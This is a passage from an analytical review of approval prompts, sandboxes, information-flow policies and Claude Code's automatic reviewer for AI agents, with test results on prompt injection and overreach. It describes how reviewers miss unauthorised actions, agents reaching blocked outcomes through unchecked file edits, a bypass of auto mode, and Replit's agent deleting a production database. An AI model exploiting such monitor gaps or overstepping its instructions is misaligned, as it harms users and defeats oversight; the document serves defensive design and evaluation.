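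Most people would learn to skim the ledger, which would take less effort but also make the ledger less useful. Each volunteer made only 12 decisions, so the study can't show how soon this would happen. Varying the screen's appearance might slow the decline in attention, as it did for repeated warnings. The statement's wording would vary too, but people would have little reason to keep reading it after thousands of harmless statements in a row.

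Some kinds of friction also work better than others for the time they take. In the experiment with file permissions, making people wait ten seconds instead of five reduced approvals of the harmless request about as much as approvals of the dangerous one, so the longer wait made people refuse more often without helping them tell the two apart. Retyping takes longest, and Busse and colleagues note that people did not get faster at it with practice in the earlier studies. Dragging the mouse took a median of 37 seconds the first time, largely because people had to learn how, and under five seconds after practice. Dragging is probably the better choice for routine use, and retyping for rare actions that could do severe damage.

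The extra time the ledger takes depends mostly on how often the application prompts the user. Someone who answers five prompts a day would lose less than a minute and a half a day by using the ledger instead of a conventional prompt.

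## Choosing which actions a person must approve

Developers can reduce the number of approval prompts by ranking actions by risk, confining the agent, setting rules in advance, having the user approve a whole plan, or leaving routine decisions to an automatic reviewer. Each method lets some actions run that no person has reviewed. Which actions these are matters, because an attacker will aim for them.

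Wang and colleagues surveyed 21 agent products, 59 academic papers and 26 security add-ons as of April 2026. Sixteen products let users limit what the agent can reach, 15 asked for approval while the agent worked, and 14 accepted written rules. No method gave strong protection with little effort from the user.

### Ranking actions by harm and reversibility

A prompt is worth showing if, on average, it prevents more loss than it costs in time:

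*p* × *c* × *H* > *t* + *f* × *r*

Here *p* is the chance that the action is injected, *c* is the catch rate, *H* is the loss if an injected action runs, *t* is the time it takes to answer, *f* is the false refusal rate and *r* is the time a false refusal wastes. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 1 action in 10,000 is injected, the approver catches half of those and refuses 3 per cent of legitimate actions, and a false refusal wastes two minutes. If an answer takes 16 seconds, the prompt saves more time than it takes, on average, only when an injected action would cause a loss of more than about 110 hours of work. Leaking a customer database could easily cause a loss that large, but misfiling a document wouldn't.

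The chance of injection matters as much as the harm. If 1 in 100 actions results from an injection after the agent opens a stranger's email, the threshold for asking drops to about an hour of work. A developer could therefore ask for approval of moderately harmful actions only when the agent has read outside text.

Making actions reversible lowers the possible loss, so fewer of them need an approval prompt. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) compares approval methods for coding agents in a system that rolls back any command the approver blocks.

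The formula omits two effects. Prompts also let people catch the agent's own mistakes, which justifies asking more often, but each extra prompt may make people less attentive to the others.

Ranking does not protect against harm done through low-ranked actions. *Measuring the Permission Gate* reports that, in tests, agents without the usual command for a clean-up task often got the same result by editing files, which Claude Code's automatic reviewer did not check. Developers should therefore rank actions by their effects, whichever tool the agent uses. Wang and colleagues consider risk-based prompting the most promising approach. They cite an academic system, RTBAS, that prevented every targeted attack in its tests and completed only 2 per cent less work, but no product they surveyed had adopted it.

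### Sandboxes, standing rules and plans

With a sandbox, the application asks for approval only when an action would cross the boundary around the files and network addresses the agent may use. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes this feature of Claude Code, which cut the number of prompts by 84 per cent, according to company figures that Wang and colleagues cite. At that rate, a person would answer 32 prompts a day instead of 200. If every injected action crossed the boundary, attacks would make up 1 in 1,600 of the remaining prompts instead of 1 in 10,000.

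The 84 per cent figure measures interruptions, not safety. A hijacked agent can still damage anything inside the sandbox and send data out by any route the user has permitted. The email to the auditor uses such a route, because sending it is part of the job. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic revised its designs after failures along permitted outbound routes. Someone also has to configure the sandbox for each new capability. But the sandbox's limits hold even if neither the model nor the user notices the attack. Anthropic makes this case for containment, arguing that any defence based on probabilities will miss something.

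Standing rules save people from answering the same question again, but they also remove the chance to judge each case. In Yan's experiment, people with standing rules blocked less overreach than people who judged every action. Standing rules also tend to grow broader over time. Wang and colleagues found only two products that supported narrowing an agent's permissions, although most of the products Michael and Roesner later tried allowed it to some extent. Wang and colleagues also describe how Replit's coding agent deleted a production database in July 2025. An overly broad configuration had given the agent write access to live systems during a development task.

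Approving a plan replaces many decisions with one, and users reject plans far more often than single commands. The coding agent Devin adds a second checkpoint where the user reviews the finished code. But a user who approves only the plan doesn't control what the agent does after reading new text. An application can compare each later action with the plan and ask the user about any that differ. In the invoice case, though, the plan would include emailing report.csv to the auditor, so the injected email would match the plan.

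### Measuring how much an agent can do alone

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, propose a way to measure the benefit of asking less. The team, most of whom work at Microsoft, defines autonomy as the share of consequential actions that an agent can take without human approval while security rules still hold. The rules depend on information-flow control, which works as follows:

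1. Software labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted, and records who may read it.
2. Anything the agent makes from several pieces takes the most restrictive of their labels. If *z* comes from *x* and *y*, its label is the "join" of theirs, written ℓ*z* = ℓ*x* ⊔ ℓ*y*.
3. Before a consequential action, the software checks the labels against a policy. It may require that no untrusted text influenced the decision, or that every recipient may read the data.
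4. If the action passes, it runs. If it fails, the application asks a person.

Kolluri and colleagues then report the total number of approvals needed across all the tasks an agent completed, and TCR@*k*, the share of tasks it completed with at most *k* approvals each. TCR@0 is therefore the share it completed with no approvals.

Their own agent, Prudentia, knows the policies and plans around them. It keeps untrusted text hidden from the model that makes the plan, and opens it only when the task requires. They compared it with three other agents on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. The averages for GPT-5 were:

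| Agent | Approvals needed | Tasks completed without approval | All tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 52.0 | 35.1% | 72.3% |
| Same agent, with label checks | 40.4 | 43.4% | 72.3% |
| FIDES, which also hides untrusted text | 41.3 | 57.1% | 78.9% |
| Prudentia | 7.3 | 72.7% | 80.0% |

The gains depended on the model. With the older GPT-4o, Prudentia needed 23.8 approvals and FIDES needed 7.8, and both completed fewer tasks than the agents that hid nothing. Prudentia with GPT-4o also cost roughly four to ten times as much per task as the simple agent with label checks, although the researchers had not tried to reduce the cost.

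On WASP, a test with simulated websites, attacks diverted the ordinary agent in 15 to 61 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the site. None diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals. However, the tasks only involved commenting on a post or voting for it, so the agent never had to read the untrusted text.

Kolluri and colleagues assume that approvers stop every injected action, so these results cannot show how well people would handle the remaining prompts. The count of approvals also leaves out tasks the agent failed to complete, and in those tasks it often kept trying actions that broke the rules.

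That assumption is especially important for one of Prudentia's methods of reducing prompts, in which the user endorses a piece of outside text and the agent then treats it as trusted. If an email lists ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. But if the user overlooks a planted eleventh job, the agent can carry that out too without asking. The user has to spot the danger in the text before seeing what the agent would do with it.

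In the invoice case, Prudentia could prepare the summary without opening the vendor's note, so the planted instruction would have no effect. If it opened the note without an endorsement, the email to the auditor would need approval, provided someone had marked the raw rows as off limits to the auditor. A correct file of totals would trigger the same approval prompt, because its label also comes from the raw rows.

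### How an automatic reviewer decides

Auto mode in Claude Code doesn't depend on labels. A model judges whether each action fits what the user asked for. Anthropic described the process in March 2026:

1. A detector scans whatever the agent's tools return. If the text looks like an injection, the detector adds a warning before the agent reads it.
2. The agent proposes an action. File reads, searches and anything covered by a narrow standing rule run at once.
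3. Edits inside the project folder also run at once, because the user can inspect and undo them with version control.
4. Shell commands, web requests, outside tools and most other actions go to the reviewer. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the text its tools returned.
5. A fast filter, instructed to lean towards blocking, answers yes or no. If it raises no objection, the action runs.
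6. If the filter objects, the model reasons through the same material at length and makes the final decision.
7. A blocked action goes back to the agent with a reason, and the agent looks for a safer way. After repeated blocks, a person takes over, or the program stops if nobody is there.

The agent can also delegate work to a subagent, which would treat the agent's instructions as coming from the user. The reviewer therefore checks the task when the agent hands it over.

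Adding the slower second check greatly reduces interruptions but lets through more actions that overstep the agent's instructions. In Anthropic's tests, the fast filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5 per cent of ordinary actions and missed 6.6 per cent of real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. With both stages, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent and missed 17 per cent.

Another option is to ask a person whenever the two stages disagree. At those rates, someone whose agent took 200 ordinary actions a day would get about 16 prompts for them. Of every 100 overstepping actions, the person would also see the roughly 10 that the second stage now clears by mistake. How many of those they would refuse is unknown, but in Yan's experiment people approved nearly half of the overreach that a model referred to them.

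Anthropic has since added rules that the reviewer is designed never to override, including one against sending secrets to outside parties. A user who wants to do something these rules forbid has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

### What the tests found

*Measuring the Permission Gate* reported the worst results, from an independent benchmark called AmPermBench. The benchmark has 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as one to clean up branches of a software project without naming them. Claude Code took 253 actions on these requests, and auto mode missed 81.0 per cent of the unauthorised ones (95 per cent confidence interval 73.8 to 87.4). More than a third of all the actions were edits in the project folder, and these edits never reached the reviewer.

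The reviewer did little better on the 160 actions it saw. It blocked 29.7 per cent of the unauthorised actions and 31.9 per cent of the authorised ones, so its sensitivity (d′), or ability to tell the two kinds apart, was about zero in this sample. Some of the labels used to score it may be debatable, because a model judge assigned them and people then checked them, according to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*.

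The other published tests used clearer cases. In a pilot for Anthropic, the safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into coding sessions. After engineers strengthened the reviewer, its miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent, though that figure includes attacks the engineers had already seen. On a separate set they never saw, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those the old one had caught.

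| Source | What the reviewer judged | Missed | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 52 real actions that overstepped instructions | 17% | – |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 1,000 generated attempts to leak data | 5.7% | – |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 10,000 ordinary actions | – | 0.4% |
| *Measuring the Permission Gate* | 253 actions on ambiguous tasks | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| Apollo Research's pilot | Synthetic attacks, after the changes | 7% | Not given |
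| Anthropic's study of paid testers | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% | Not given |

Averaging these rates would be meaningless because they come from different versions of the reviewer and mostly reflect how hard each set of cases was. Nobody knows how common each kind of case is in real use, so there is also no sound way to weight them.

### No successful injections in 720 attempts

Anthropic also commissioned a prompt injection test from another company, Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Even with permission checks bypassed and no other safeguards, only 0.09 per cent succeeded on average, or about two in 2,160 if each model faced 720 attempts. Because the models themselves resisted almost every attack, the test provides very little evidence of how well the reviewer works.

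OpenAI's Codex provides better evidence that a reviewer helps. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03 per cent of the time with full access and 5.83 per cent with automatic review, though the sandbox may account for part of the drop. OpenAI has since changed the reviewer.

No attack succeeded, but if repeating a scenario always gave the same result, the test amounts to only 72 trials, and the true success rate for similar attacks could be as high as about 4 per cent (the upper 95 per cent confidence limit). Trajectory Labs had also tuned the attacks against an older Claude model, and nobody adapted them to the models or the reviewer under test.

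Later in August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger got harmful code past auto mode in three or four of every five runs, depending on the set-up. Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, notes that these are small samples and not a general success rate. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, acknowledges that the attack was not a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed planted instructions. The attack therefore doesn't contradict Trajectory Labs' result, but it shows that resisting injections is not enough to keep an agent safe. In a few runs, the agent noticed the harmful program and tried to stop it, but the reviewer blocked the agent's attempt.

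### Selection effects and the vendor's interest

Among the sessions Anthropic flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with auto mode contained serious unrequested harm. The comparison depends on how often the company flagged each kind of session, which it does not report. The two rates may be equal, but if it flagged 1 per cent of manual sessions and 3 per cent of auto mode sessions, it would have found serious harm in 0.063 per cent of all manual sessions and 0.072 per cent of all auto mode sessions, reversing the ranking.

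The sessions also came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. Manual approval may look more dangerous than it is if users prefer it for delicate work on live systems.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the outcome. It reports that auto mode users on its business plans complete about 25 per cent more code changes, and it paid for the injection test. It also published unfavourable numbers, including the 17 per cent miss rate. But *Ajar* (2026) explains that outsiders can't inspect the reviewer's source code and have to test it inside Claude Code.

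### Whether a model should decide

Wang and colleagues warn that planted text may fool a model judge along with the agent. They also object that the judge relies on the user's request, which is often vague. "Fix this bug" doesn't settle whether the agent may restart a server, and a user who writes "read the file and follow its instructions" has apparently authorised whatever an attacker put in the file. *Ajar* illustrates how much weight the reviewer gives to the user's words. Auto mode allowed every action tested when the instruction came in the user's message.

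Defenders reply that a model doesn't tire and that engineers can control what it reads. Anthropic hides tool results from its reviewer model so that planted text cannot reach it directly, and hides the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. The reviewer was worse at judging overreach when it could read both. When Anthropic hid the user's messages as well, the reviewer missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for.

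Because of this separation, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up a detail or made it up. The separation is also incomplete, because an agent can copy an attacker's words into a command, which the reviewer then reads.

For the invoice email, the reviewer might do better than a person with a conventional prompt, because it would have the restriction "summary totals only" and the steps that produced report.csv, which the prompt doesn't show. Anthropic has not published separate results for such cases.

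Automatic review also obscures who made a decision. When the reviewer mistakes a vague request for consent, the action goes ahead as if the user had agreed to something they never considered. Wang and colleagues point out that people cannot judge how far to trust a check they can't see. Manual approval at least records who clicked, but someone who clicks without reading the prompt has hardly made a decision.

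Wang and colleagues also argued from industry practice, since in April 2026 they found no product that relied on a model to compare actions with the user's intent. That argument is now much weaker, because auto mode is the starting mode for terminal and VS Code sessions on every Claude Code plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). The model doesn't have sole control, since a person can still take over after repeated blocks. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and when auto mode launched, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using it in isolated environments.

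### Sorting 200 actions

These methods work best in combination. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day, and the user currently approves each one on a conventional screen. A developer could sort them like this (the numbers are illustrative):

| Kind of action | Run | Block | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and editing files in a sandbox with backups | 160 | 0 | 0 |
| Commands and web requests that leave the sandbox, judged by an automatic reviewer | 28 | 1 | 1 |
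| Messages to people outside the organisation | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Payments, permanent deletions and changes to production systems | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Sending passwords or access keys outside | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 188 | 2 | 10 |

The user now answers 10 prompts instead of 200, so the application can use a screen that gives more information and takes longer to answer. At the median times Hossain and colleagues measured, 200 conventional prompts take about 54 minutes, and 10 prompts with their ledger take under six. False refusals would fall from about 17 a day to one or two.

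Whether sorting is safer depends on how many injected actions are blocked by fixed rules or shown to the user. With conventional prompts for every action, the user would stop 45 of every 100 injected actions, at the rate Hossain and colleagues found. If, after sorting, fixed rules block 10 of the 100, 70 reach the user and 20 run unseen, then the user stops about 53 at the ledger's 76 per cent catch rate, for a total of 63 stopped. If the rules still blocked 10 but only 40 reached the user, the total would be about 40, which is worse than prompting for everything. With 10 blocked, about 46 must reach the user for sorting to match conventional prompts.

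Both catch rates are probably too high for ordinary use, where attacks are rare. If someone facing 200 prompts a day caught only 14 per cent of attacks, as Anthropic's testers did, the sorted version could stop more attacks even if far fewer of them triggered a prompt. But an attacker who learned how the developer had sorted the actions would aim for the 188 that run without a prompt.

The sorting can also go out of date. If a colleague later shared the sandboxed folder with the auditor, saving the raw invoice rows there would disclose them, but the application would still let the agent save them without approval.
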